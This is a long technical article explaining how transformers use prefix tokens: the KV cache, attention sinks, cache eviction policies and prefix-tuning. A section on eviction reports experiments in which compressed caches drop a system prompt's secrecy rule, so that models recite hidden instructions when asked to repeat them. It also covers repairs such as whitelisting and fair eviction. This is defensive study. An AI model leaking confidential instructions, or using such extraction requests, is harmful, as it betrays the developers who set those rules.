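# How the first tokens of a transformer's input shape what follows, and how far a fixed prefix can steer it

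## How a transformer stores and rereads its first tokens

A large language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes by repeatedly predicting the next token. Most current models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from all the tokens before it. Developers use this to influence a model by placing their own text before the user's input. A system prompt, for example, sets out how the model should behave in a given product, and a persona prompt tells the model who to be, such as "You are a physicist". Anything that comes before the user's input is called a prefix, whether it is ordinary text or trained vectors that match no words.

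Writing a prefix takes minutes and doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. How much a prefix can change depends on whether we are asking if later tokens can read it, if they do read it, or if it changes the model's behaviour in the way its author wanted. The transformer's design largely determines whether later tokens can read the prefix. It also explains some of the cases where they don't read it or the model doesn't behave as the author wanted.

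### Predicting one token at a time

Call the prefix s, the user's input x and the reply y, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The model assigns a probability to a whole reply by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

p(y | s, x) = ∏ₜ p(yₜ | s, x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

At each step the model outputs one factor of this product, a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

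The model conditions every token of a reply on the prefix, so the prefix can shift the thousandth token as well as the first. Small shifts multiply. A prefix that doubles the probability of each of ten successive tokens makes that phrase 1,024 times as likely. But the model also conditions each token on the reply so far, which grows while the prefix stays the same length.

### One attention head, step by step

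*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. One half of the model encoded the source sentence, and the other wrote the translation. Most of today's language models keep only the half that writes. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream.

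Each layer has a feed-forward part, which processes every position separately, and an attention part, which moves information between positions. Any effect of a prefix on later text must therefore pass through attention. The attention part contains several heads that work in parallel. At position i, where the residual stream holds the vector hᵢ, one head does the following.

1. It multiplies hᵢ by three learned matrices to get a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Every other position gets its own three vectors in the same way.
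2. It scores each position j by the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, which is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and divides by √d, where d is the length of a key. For random entries with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance d, so without the division long keys would produce extreme scores and make training harder.
3. It sets the score of every position after i to minus infinity. This is the causal mask: a position may read itself and what came earlier, never what comes later.
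4. It turns the scores zᵢⱼ into attention weights with the softmax function, αᵢⱼ = exp(zᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(zᵢₘ). The weights sum to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and a score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly 0.
5. It adds up the values in proportion to the weights: rᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ.
6. It multiplies rᵢ by a fourth learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at position i.

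After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

Elhage and colleagues point out that which positions an attention head attends to is separable from what information it moves from them. A prefix token's key helps determine how much weight later positions give it, and its value determines what information they receive from it. A large weight is therefore weak evidence that a token's content matters. Many heads put much of their weight on the very first position regardless of which token is there, a pattern researchers call an attention sink.

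### The KV cache

*Prefix caching*, a page in Modular's engineering handbook, divides generation into two phases. In the prefill phase, the model processes the whole prompt in one pass and stores the key and value of every token at every layer in the KV cache. In the decode phase, it generates the reply one token at a time. For each new token, the model computes a query, matches it against all the stored keys, reads the stored values, and adds the token's key and value to the cache. It doesn't store queries because no later position uses them.

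The causal mask makes the cache valid. A token's vectors depend only on that token and the ones before it, so appending text cannot change them. Caching therefore saves a great deal of computation without changing the output, apart from rounding. The cache keeps an entry for each prefix token rather than a summary of the prefix, and every head with full attention can access all of these entries at each new token. But layers with sliding-window attention keep only a limited number of recent tokens, so they lose direct access to the prefix once the conversation outgrows the window.

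Rounding matters a little because floating-point addition has small errors that depend on the order of addition, and runs with and without a cache add in different orders. *The Illusion of Equivalence* (Chodavarapu and Xu, 2026) compared such runs in three small open models on school mathematics problems. With 32-bit numbers, no token differed on any of the 600 problems given to each model. With 16-bit numbers, which are common in practice, the token flip rate was about 1%. The paper also reports that all 31,500 pairs of longer 16-bit runs diverged, mostly at the first generated token. That is hard to reconcile with a 1% flip rate, and the 32-bit comparison is the better guide to the effect of caching itself. Similar differences appear between identical requests to the same server. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies batch size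 as their largest source, because a server splits its sums differently depending on how many requests it handles together.

The cache takes far more room than the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Meta's 8-billion-parameter model 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each. The configuration of Llama 3.1 8B in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) adds a head dimension of 128 and a 16-bit number format, which takes 2 bytes a number. Counting one key and one value per head, a single token needs

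2 × 32 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes = 128 KiB.

The keys and values for a 2,000-token system prompt then take up 250 MiB. That is about 33,000 times the size of the prompt's text, which is about 8 kilobytes at the 3.94 characters per token that Meta measured on English samples. The keys and values would take up four times as much memory if the model's 32 query heads did not share them in groups of four.

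### Sharing a prefix between requests

Two requests that begin with the same tokens produce the same cache entries up to the first token that differs. A server can therefore compute the entries for a system prompt once and load them for every user, a technique called prefix caching. The tokens must match exactly, including whitespace. Modular gives the example of "Summarize this incident report in one paragraph" and "Summarize this incident report in three bullet points", which can share the entries for their first five words. "Write a one-paragraph summary of this incident report" means the same as the first prompt but can reuse none of its entries.

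Changing an early token changes its own keys and values. Later tokens keep their first-layer keys and values, which come straight from the tokens themselves, but they attend to the changed token at that layer, so their keys and values change from the second layer upward. Inserting or deleting a token also shifts the position of every later token, and models such as Llama use position when comparing queries with keys. The server therefore has to recompute everything after even a small change.

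OpenAI charges less for reusing a stored prefix. On its recent models, a prefix of at least 1,024 tokens qualifies for caching. Storing it costs 1.25 times the ordinary input rate, and each later use costs a tenth of the ordinary rate, or a twentieth on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship. At the one-tenth rate, using the same prefix in ten requests costs 2.15 times as much as processing it once without caching, instead of 10 times as much. OpenAI advises developers to put stable instructions first and move timestamps and user details toward the end. This pricing gives developers a financial reason to keep system prompts fixed and at the start, apart from any effect on behaviour.

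### Two routes from the prefix to the reply

A prefix affects later tokens directly, through attention to its cached vectors, and indirectly, through the tokens it has already caused the model to generate. For example, if a system prompt contains an instruction to talk like a pirate and the reply so far reads "Ahoy, matey", attention heads can attend to the stored vectors of both the instruction and the reply. A model trained to continue text would probably continue in the same style even if the instruction were removed.

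The direct route from the prefix can take more than one step. While the model processed the user's question, the question's tokens could attend to the prefix, so their stored vectors hold some information from it. An attention head that gives the prefix no weight can still pick up its influence from those vectors.

Researchers can isolate the direct route by changing stored vectors while leaving the text alone, and such changes do alter what the model writes afterwards. In *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*, Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) let a model process a prompt, then added fixed vectors to the keys and values at one position near the end of the prompt. These vectors were the average difference between prompts with worked reasoning and prompts with only answers. After this edit, Llama 3.2 3B's score rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions,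 but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K.

In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) encoded a short description of a personality trait, such as "extraverted", kept only its keys and values, and let selected heads in a few layers read them, so the instruction never appeared in the text. The model then filled in a personality questionnaire with ratings from 1 to 5. The score is the movement on the intended trait minus the drift on the others. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.775 with the stored keys and values and 0.645 with an ordinary prompt, while Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 0.270 and 0.355. Since a rating is a very short answer, earlier reply text can have contributed little, and reading the keys and values directly seems to be enough for an effect about as large as a visible prompt's.

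The indirect route causes problems when instructions change midway. In 204 test dialogues of 5, 16 or 24 turns, Liu and colleagues asked for a new style partway through. A judge model rated how well the replies fitted each style, and the score was the new style's rating minus the old one's. With Qwen3, a visible prompt scored 0.438 on average and 0.344 in the 24-turn dialogues. Hidden vectors scored higher, at 0.816 and 0.651, but the comparison is not like for like because the hidden version also included vectors that pushed the model away from the old style. The judge also rated the hidden version's replies lower in quality. Both methods did worse in the longest dialogues, as one would expect if text written under the old instruction keeps pulling the model back toward the old style.

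### Stored before the question

The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so a prefix's keys and values are the same whatever question follows. Different questions produce different queries, which put weight on different prefix entries. A system prompt with rules for refunds, deliveries and complaints therefore has to be stored in a form that suits any question, and later tokens select the rules they need.

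A simple experiment gives an idea of how much a model loses because early tokens can't read later ones. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent each prompt twice in a row, so that tokens in the second copy could read the entire first copy, including any question at its end. In February and March 2025 they tested seven models: two each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and DeepSeek V3. They used seven benchmarks and ran three of them, all multiple-choice, both with the question first and with the answer options first, which made ten set-ups per model and 70 comparisons in total. When they asked the models not to reason before answering, repetition was significantly better in 47 comparisons (at p < 0.1) and significantly worse in none.

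The largest reported gain from repeating the prompt came on a task designed for the study, in which the model sees a list of 50 names and must give the 25th. Repetition raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.33% to 97.33%. When the model first processes the list, it has not yet seen the question, so it has no information that the 25th name matters. When it processes the second copy, the vectors it computes for each name can take the question into account. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no improvement, so extra length does not explain the result. The gains on multiple-choice tests were also larger when the options came before the question, as expected given the mask.

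*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) gives firmer evidence about the cause. It tested 21 small decoder-only models on reading comprehension with the prompt in two orders. Average accuracy was 69.26% when the passage came first, followed by the question and the options, and 54.54% when the passage came last. The final token, from which the model produces its answer, can attend to the whole prompt in both orders. The models could recite the options at least as well in the weaker order, so the gap was not due to forgetting them. Nor was it due merely to an unfamiliar format, since five worked examples raised accuracy by only 3.1 points.

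Ok and Lee ran the decisive tests by intervening on the models themselves. When they kept the passage first but blocked the options from reading it, accuracy fell to 42.46%. When they kept the passage last but pasted in option vectors from the better order, accuracy rose by 6.0 percentage points. Repeating the options after the passage raised it by 8.2 points. Later tokens can read earlier tokens' vectors but cannot change them, and a system prompt comes first, as the options did in the weaker order.

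How much this matters depends on the task. In *PARTREP*, Widjaja, Kim and colleagues (2026) repeated whole prompts to a small model, Qwen 2.5-3B, and its average score over seven ordinary benchmarks rose only from 66.9 to 68.5. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 62.5 to 60.3, and the cache doubled in size. Repeating only the question seems to have no effect. In *Asking Again and Again* (2024), GPT-4o-mini answered 58% of HotPotQA questions correctly when it had the source text, whether the question appeared once or three times. Apparently vectors computed without the question are good enough for looking up a fact in a passage, but much less so for counting through a list.

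Reasoning also removes most of the handicap. When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt improved results in 5 comparisons, worsened them in 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Models often begin their reasoning by restating the request, and because the restatement comes after the question, its vectors can reflect both the question and the text before it. A model with a system prompt can likewise restate the relevant rule before applying it.

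### One sequence, marked off by special tokens

The attention computation handles a system prompt the same way as any other text. Chat software turns a conversation into a single sequence, with special tokens marking the start and end of the developer's system prompt and of each user and model message. These markers belong to the same vocabulary as ordinary words. The model looks up a vector for each and computes keys and values from it with the same matrices. Under the attention mask, the developer's text differs from later text only in its earlier position. If a model obeys text between system markers over text between user markers, it learned to do so in post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

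The order is a convention too, and companies vary it. OpenAI puts its own hidden system message first, followed by tool definitions, the developer's message and the conversation, so a developer's system prompt is often not the first thing in the model's input. Starting with GPT-6.2, OpenAI also appends one class of developer instructions after the conversation, so that developers can change them from turn to turn without invalidating the cached prefix. The model can then attend to the user's question when it computes the keys and values for these instructions. OpenAI charges the full input rate for them on every request.

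## What breaks when the first tokens are deleted from the cache

The KV cache gains an entry for every token, so long conversations can eventually fill a server's memory. Deleting old entries frees space, and experiments that do this also test how much later text depends on the start of the input. Deleting the first token can ruin everything the model writes afterwards, even if that token has no meaning. When an instruction is deleted, the model can still write fluently while ignoring the instruction.

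### Four tokens that keep a model working

The simplest way to cap the cache is a sliding window of recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) that this works until the first few tokens fall out of the window. They measured perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about each next token. A perplexity of 5 is like choosing among five equally likely tokens. On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158.07 when the cache kept only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when a cache of the same size kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

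The content of a book's first four tokens can hardly help a model predict a sentence tens of thousands of tokens later. Xiao and colleagues tested this by replacing those tokens with four line breaks. The perplexity was 5.60, which showed that the model needed some tokens at the start but that their content barely mattered.

A slower method in the same paper supports this. For each new token, the model reprocesses only the most recent stretch of text from scratch. Its predictions stay good even though the opening of the book is gone. The model now computes the vectors for the oldest token in the stretch as those of a first token. So the sliding window fails mainly because its cache lacks an entry computed at the first position, rather than because it has lost the information in the opening.

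Deleting the first tokens hurt some models far more than others. Falcon-7B's perplexity rose only from 12.12 to 17.90, while Llama-2-7B's rose from 9.59 to 3,359.95. Restoring one token was enough for Falcon-7B, but Llama-2-7B needed four. Xiao and colleagues suspect that Llama-2 came to rely on several tokens because its training samples had no consistent first token. To test this, they trained models of 160 million parameters from scratch. A model that saw the same trainable token at the start of every sample needed only that token, and reached a perplexity of 18.01 with it. Losing that token hurt the model far more than losing the first tokens hurt an ordinary model, raising its perplexity to 1,235, against 27.87 for the ordinary model.

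StreamingLLM, a method from Xiao and colleagues, keeps the first four tokens and a window of recent ones in the cache. With it, several models processed 4 million tokens at a stable perplexity, up to 22.2 times faster per token than by reprocessing the window. The method doesn't lengthen the model's memory. In one test, the answer always appeared 20 lines before the question, well inside the window. If a chatbot used StreamingLLM with a 500-token system prompt, the cache would eventually hold only the first four tokens of that prompt, though the text would remain fluent.

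### Where the attention goes

Xiao and colleagues attribute the collapse to the softmax. A head's attention weights must sum to 1, so even when no token is relevant, the weight has to go somewhere. The first position is a convenient place because every later token can attend to it. Their paper introduced the term "attention sink" for this.

Deleting a sink raises all the other attention weights in a head. If the deleted entries held a share e of the head's attention, the softmax multiplies each remaining weight by 1/(1 − e), which is a factor of 5 when the first token held 0.8. The head then adds a large mixture of irrelevant values to the residual stream, and the next layers receive vectors unlike any in training.

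To count how many heads behave this way, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, use a measure called the sink rate. For a model with L layers and H heads per layer, on a text of T tokens, it is

sink rate = (1 / LH) Σ over all heads of 1[ (1/T) Σᵢ αᵢ₁ > ε ].

Here αᵢ₁ is the weight that position i gives to the first token, and the bracket counts as 1 if the head's average exceeds the threshold ε and as 0 otherwise. With ε at 0.8, the rate was 45.97% for Llama 3.1 8B, 73.49% for the 70B model and 78.29% for the 405B model. According to the paper's introduction, almost 80% of the attention in the 405B model goes to the start token, a special marker that opens every text. This share of attention is a different quantity from the share of heads above the threshold, but the two figures are compatible. If 78.29% of heads each give the marker more than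 0.8 of their attention, the average over all heads is at least 62.6%.

Even a large attention weight on the start token adds little to a head's output, because the token's value vector is unusually short. Barbero and colleagues illustrate this with one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it, and this token has the longest value vector in the example. Otherwise the head attends to the start token, which has the shortest. The head therefore works like an if-statement whose default is close to a no-op, adding almost nothing to the residual stream.

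*SinkRouter* (2026) also reports that attention heads dominated by the start token tend to contribute less to the residual stream while a model generates text. According to *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026), the numbers in a sink's value vector vary much less than those in other tokens' value vectors, and the sink forms regardless of meaning.

### Why doing nothing is useful

Attention mixes information between positions. Too much of this is harmful, because after many layers of averaging the vectors at different positions become hard to tell apart. Barbero and colleagues argue that models learn sinks to keep the mixing in check. They measure mixing by asking how much the final vector at position j would change if the input vector at position i changed slightly, and they prove an upper bound:

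‖∂hⱼ(L) / ∂hᵢ(0)‖ ≤ Cᴸ × Σ ᾱ_L(j, k_{L−1}) × … × ᾱ₂(k₂, k₁) × ᾱ₁(k₁, i)

The sum runs over every path i → k₁ → … → j that moves up one layer at each step. The term ᾱ(a, b) is the sum of the weights that position a gives to position b across the heads of that layer, plus 1/H when a = b, because the residual stream carries each vector up to the next layer. C is the largest factor by which any layer can amplify a small change.

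The smallest interesting case has two layers of one head each. Suppose there is no start token, and position j splits its attention evenly between position i and itself, while i can attend only to itself. Two paths lead from i to j. The path through i at the first layer contributes 2 × 0.5, and the path through j contributes 0.5 × 1.5, so the sum is 1.75. If we add a start token that receives 0.8 of the attention from both positions, and j divides the rest evenly, the sum falls to 1.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.23. No path from i to j runs through the start token, because the causal mask prevents it from attending to i, so attention sent to the start token doesn't contribute to mixing.

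The same arithmetic applies when i is part of a system prompt. A strong sink limits how much any single word of the prompt can change the vectors after it. But this is only an upper bound, and it assumes the attention weights stay fixed, although changing a word also changes which tokens attend to it.

Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea directly by changing one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and following the effect through the layers of Gemma 7B. The change spread much more widely when they removed the start token. This fits the theory, but a model that has always seen a start token may also malfunction without one for reasons other than increased mixing.

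That risk is real in other models of about 120 million parameters from the same paper. When the start token had always come first in training, removing it cut the sink rate from 90.84% to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56 (a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900). When the start token had not always come first in training, the first ordinary token served as the sink, and the loss was 2.70 without a start token and 2.69 with one.

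Better evidence for the theory comes from varying the length of the training texts while keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. Models trained on 128-token texts developed almost no sinks, while models trained on longer texts developed many, with similar final losses. The theory predicts this pattern because attention has more tokens to mix in longer texts. The simpler account, in which heads need somewhere to put unwanted weight, also predicts it, because longer texts contain more irrelevant tokens.

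### How a model recognises the first position

A model doesn't need a special marker to find the start of a text. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the process in Llama models and found that two layers suffice. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single value vector. Every later token gets an average of several values, which partly cancel, so its output tends to be shorter. If the values all have length 1 and the same cosine similarity c with a common direction, the expected squared length of the output is

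c² + (1 − c²) × E[Σ pᵢ²],

where the pᵢ are the attention weights. At the first position the only weight is 1, and the result is 1. If c² is 0.3 and a token spreads its attention evenly over ten positions, the result is 0.37. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start marker, the measured length after the first attention layer was 0.87 for the first token and 0.59 for the token at index 64.

The feed-forward parts of the first two layers then amplify this difference. They make the vector at the first position very long and point it in nearly the same direction whichever token is there. As a result, removing Llama 3.1 8B's start marker barely changed the sink rate from the third layer upward, which was 95.39% with the marker and 95.35% without it (ε = 0.3).

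GPT-2 produces the same result by a different mechanism. It adds a learned position vector to each token's own vector, and Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, altered each separately. On average, tokens in the second half of a text gave the first position 0.563 of their attention. Erasing the first token's own vector left 99.7% of that attention, while replacing its position vector with the second position's left 3.0%. They also found that the sink depends on a learned bias in GPT-2's queries. Many newer models form sinks without such a bias, so more than one circuit must be able to produce them.

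Mistral 7B's sink seems to depend on the marker itself. When Peng and colleagues removed the marker, the sink rate fell from 87.45% to 1.87%, and the loss improved slightly, from 2.44 to 2.39. They attribute this to training with a sliding window, which soon moves past the first token. A model can therefore lose its sink without breaking down if its training prepared it for that.

The evidence on Llama isn't entirely consistent. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) reports that moving the start marker to position 8 moved the sink there in both Llama and Mistral, and that putting a random uncommon token first suppressed the sink at the first position. Peng and colleagues found that the sink formed again at Llama's first position without any marker. Perhaps either the marker or the first position can produce the sink in Llama, and the marker takes precedence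 when present, but that wouldn't explain the result with the uncommon token.

The same paper also tested what the sinks contain by training classifiers to identify a text's topic from the vector at a single position. At the positions that drew the most attention, accuracy was at or below chance. In Qwen-2.5-3B, for example, a position with an attention share of 0.991 gave an accuracy of 0.219. The best accuracy, 0.415, came from a position in Mistral 7B with an attention share of 0.0038.

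### Models without a sink

If sinks exist so that heads can do nothing, a model with another way to do nothing shouldn't need them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a gate to each head. The model computes numbers between 0 and 1 from the current token's vector and multiplies the head's output by them. When these numbers are near 0, the head adds almost nothing to the model's computation, whichever tokens it attended to.

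In the ungated model, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average, and 83% in one layer. With the gate, these figures fell to 4.8% and 4%. In a 15-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, the gate also lowered perplexity from 6.026 to 5.761 and raised the MMLU score from 58.79 to 60.82. It slowed the model by less than 2%.

Removing sinks doesn't by itself improve a model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) reports that models whose attention lacks normalization have no sinks but perform worse or train less stably. Peng and colleagues helped models form the sink earlier in training, and those models did about as well as gated ones. The benefit appears to come from giving heads a reliable way to hold back their output.

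Large production models now use gates. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which uses gates in its 24 ordinary attention layers. Its other 69 layers keep a running state of fixed size instead of one entry per token, so they hold no system prompt entries that a server could keep or delete, and the model overwrites parts of the state as it reads on. Rizwan and colleagues also trained four models of about a million parameters each, in which the gate did not reproduce its published effect. Models that small are a weak guide to large ones, but the amount of attention on the first token and the model's preference for early or late facts varied independently, so removing the sink may not improve recall of early text.

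### Whether a sink can carry information

Some researchers think that sinks do more than absorb attention. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) studied models that process video, sound and text, and removed heads from Qwen2.5-Omni one at a time. Removing a head with a sink score of 0.7553 improved the model's results by 1.36%, but removing one with a score of 0.7755 worsened them by 3.91%. Heavy attention to a sink therefore doesn't make a head dispensable. This result is compatible with the no-op account, since the apostrophe head in Gemma is also inactive most of the time but useful when it acts.

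Yoo and colleagues argue that the sink's value, though small, works as a shared bias that nudges the output at every position in the same direction. When they suppressed the sink by zeroing the largest number in its keys, accuracy on a video test fell from 65.79% to 61.31%. The drop shows that the model depends on the sink, but not how much of the loss comes from removing the bias and how much from redirecting attention. The sliding window had already shown in 2023 that redirected attention does damage.

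Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) show in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* that attention weights alone aren't enough to determine what a sink does. They distinguish no-op sinks, which add almost nothing to a head's output, from broadcast sinks, which send a substantial shared vector to many positions. No-op sinks can be identified by their short value vectors. If a head gives a position at least 1 − ε of its attention and produces an output no longer than δ, the value at that position can't be longer than (δ + εV)/(1 − ε), where V is the length of the longest value. For example, if the sink gets 90% of the attention and the output is at most 5% of V, the sink's value is at most a sixth of V. They found both types in DINOv2-G, an image model. Some sinks had values less than a fifth of the usual length, and others had values of ordinary length.

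Image models have no causal mask, so a sink can collect information from the whole picture before sending it out. In a decoder-only language model, the first token can attend only to itself, so its keys and values are the same in every text that begins with that token. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) lifted this restriction at a single layer, letting the start token attend to the entire prompt. The start token then carried information about the input, and the sink weakened as attention moved to more meaningful tokens. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose to 74.27%, from 72.62% with ordinary step-by-step prompting. The gain is modest relative to the variation between runs, and Yoo and colleagues got at most a quarter of a point from a similar change.

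A large attention weight on the first token is therefore not evidence that its content steers the reply. In many models, that token is a marker that precedes every system prompt, and its stored vectors are the same whether the prompt asks for a pirate or a tax adviser. The model may need those vectors to work, but they can't determine which role it plays. This matters when measuring a prefix's influence by its prefix share, the sum of the attention weights that a head gives to the prefix. If the share is 0.85 but the start token alone receives 0.80, the rest of the prefix receives only 0.05.

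### Deleting instructions

The words of an instruction usually get small attention weights, so deleting them barely changes the softmax output for the other tokens. If a sentence holds 2% of a head's attention, removing it raises every other weight by about 2%. The model still writes normally and loses only the information in that sentence.

Servers have a reason to delete such entries, because they store a system prompt for many users and reread it for every token they generate. An eviction policy is a rule for choosing which entries to drop, and the compression ratio is the share of entries dropped. In *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025) tested five policies on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 14B. StreamingLLM chooses entries by position. H2O, SnapKV and TOVA keep the tokens that receive the most attention. H2O counts attention from later tokens, SnapKV from the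 last few tokens of the prompt, and TOVA from the very last token. K-Norm keeps the tokens with the shortest key vectors, because short keys tend to attract attention.

The first test used IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions a program can check, such as a requirement to reply in a certain language. When a prompt contained several instructions, Llama 3 under StreamingLLM followed those about language almost perfectly at low compression, but quickly stopped following them as compression increased. It kept following other types at higher compression. It also tolerated more compression when a prompt contained one instruction rather than several. Some types of instruction are evidently more fragile than others, but that can't fully explain the results, because the same types declined differently when they shared a prompt.

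Chen and colleagues call the other cause eviction bias, meaning that a policy deletes more of one instruction than of another. StreamingLLM has this bias because it keeps only the first few tokens and the most recent ones. If a system prompt consists of an 80-token confidentiality rule followed by an 80-token task description, StreamingLLM at a compression ratio of 0.5 keeps the first 4 tokens and the last 76, which is 5% of the confidentiality rule and 95% of the task description.

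In an experiment on this kind of case, system prompts began with an order to keep the instructions secret, followed by an instruction from IFEval. After the prompt was compressed, the model was asked either to do the task or to repeat all its previous instructions. The models still did the task well at very high compression, but they soon stopped obeying the secrecy order. With StreamingLLM, they recited more of the hidden text as compression rose, then less at the highest ratios because too little of the text was left to recite. Leakage is therefore worst at intermediate ratios, where the model has lost the secrecy order but can still reproduce the hidden text.

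This failure is hard for a developer to notice because the missing rule matters only when a user asks a question it was meant to cover. The model still answers ordinary requests normally, and a test of the product's main task would show almost no loss.

When the secrecy order came last, the problem reversed, though not symmetrically, and the models performed the task much worse as compression rose. StreamingLLM, SnapKV and H2O all tended to keep whatever came later in the prompt. Developers who put their most important rule first would therefore give it the least protection under these policies.

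A policy has to keep the cache entries that carry an instruction's meaning, and deleting evenly across instructions doesn't guarantee that. K-Norm removed similar shares of both instructions, yet instruction following was worse with it than with the other policies.

### Choosing what to keep

Chen and colleagues tried two repairs that leave the compression ratio unchanged. The first, whitelisting, protects chosen tokens from deletion. The team protected the part of the secrecy order that forbids disclosure and supplies a stock refusal, and let the policy choose the remaining entries. The second, fair eviction, requires the policy to keep the same fraction of each instruction. In the example with two 80-token instructions, the fair version of StreamingLLM keeps the first 4 tokens and divides the other 76 places between the instructions in proportion to their remaining tokens, so the rule keeps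 41 tokens and the task keeps 39.

Each repair's score is half its gain in task accuracy plus half its reduction in leakage, both on scales from 0 to 1. The table gives the average scores over compression ratios from 0.4 to 0.7, with Llama 3 8B first and Qwen2.5 14B second.

| Policy | Text it tended to keep | Gain from whitelisting | Gain from fair eviction |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamingLLM | Later instruction | 0.196 / 0.169 | 0.220 / 0.183 |
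| SnapKV | Later instruction | 0.051 / 0.124 | 0.047 / 0.048 |
| TOVA | Secrecy order, in either position | 0.028 / 0.070 | 0.025 / 0.016 |
| H2O | Later instruction | 0.020 / 0.114 | 0.006 / 0.020 |
| K-Norm | Earlier instruction, slightly | 0.001 / 0.082 | 0.024 / 0.014 |

StreamingLLM gained most, as expected, since its policy has the crudest bias. Several of the other gains are too small to distinguish from zero, including H2O's 0.006 with fair eviction. The whitelisting results also somewhat overstate the method's benefit, because the whitelist protected exactly the words that the leakage test depended on. A developer would have to guess in advance which words to protect. Fair eviction needs less guesswork, but someone still has to mark where one instruction ends and the next begins, and it treats a safety rule and a formatting preference as equally important.

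These experiments used only two models, both small and several generations old, and the effects differed between models and between policies. Chen and colleagues compressed each system prompt only once, after the model had read it and before the user's request arrived. They didn't test deletion during a conversation, when the policy must choose what to delete without knowing what the user will ask later. Lapses can also occur without deletion. In a further test with system prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 words, the models leaked the text even with the full cache, and instructions can lose influence over a long conversation while all their entries remain in the cache.

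A perfect eviction policy is probably impractical. In *A Probabilistic Interpretation of KV Cache Eviction* (2026), Geh, Israel and colleagues consider a single attention head with given keys, queries and values. They prove that deciding whether a given number of cache entries can reproduce the full attention output to within a given error is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of entries.

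The core of the proof is a special case in which every key and query is 1, every value is a single number, and the policy must keep half the entries without any error in the output. All the attention weights are then equal, so the output is the average of the values. The kept half has the same average as the whole only if it has the same sum as the deleted half. Deciding whether a list of numbers can be split into halves of equal size and equal sum is NP-complete.

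Eviction in practice is harder than the problem in the proof, because the proof concerns a single query that is already known, while a server must keep the entries that future queries will need. But the proof rules out only efficient methods that are right in every case. Approximate policies often do well on ordinary benchmarks, and Chen and colleagues' tests show which kinds of prompt those benchmarks leave out.

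Geh and colleagues propose a way to correct for deleted cache entries. Their method chooses which entries to keep at random, with known probabilities, and records how often it drew each one. It then uses the probabilities and counts to reweight the surviving entries so that they also stand in for the deleted ones. The error shrinks in proportion to the number of draws. At equal compression, the method was competitive with existing policies and more consistent across tasks. On average, reweighting corrects the distortion that deletion causes in the softmax. But if the draw misses the few tokens that carry a prohibition, reweighting the surviving entries won't restore it.

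## Learned prefixes on a frozen model

Training a prefix shows how far it can steer a frozen model. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) kept a language model's weights fixed and used gradient descent, the usual training method, to find keys and values to place before the input. This is the strongest kind of prefix because its vectors don't have to match any words.

### What prefix-tuning trains

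Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so a developer with fifty tasks has to store fifty copies of the model. Prefix-tuning stores only a small matrix for each task. The matrix has one row per prefix position, and each row holds that position's key and value for every layer. The model processes everything after the prefix in the usual way. Training changes only the matrix P, to maximise

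Σ log p(y | P, x)

over the training examples, where x is an input and y is the desired output.

GPT-2 Medium has 24 layers, and each layer holds a key and a value of 1,024 numbers each for every position. One prefix position therefore takes 24 × 2 × 1,024 = 49,152 numbers, and ten positions take 491,520. Li and Liang trained about 500,000 numbers for one dataset and 250,000 for two others, while the model has 345 million weights. Training these numbers directly was unstable, so they generated them from a smaller matrix with a feed-forward network, which they discarded after training.

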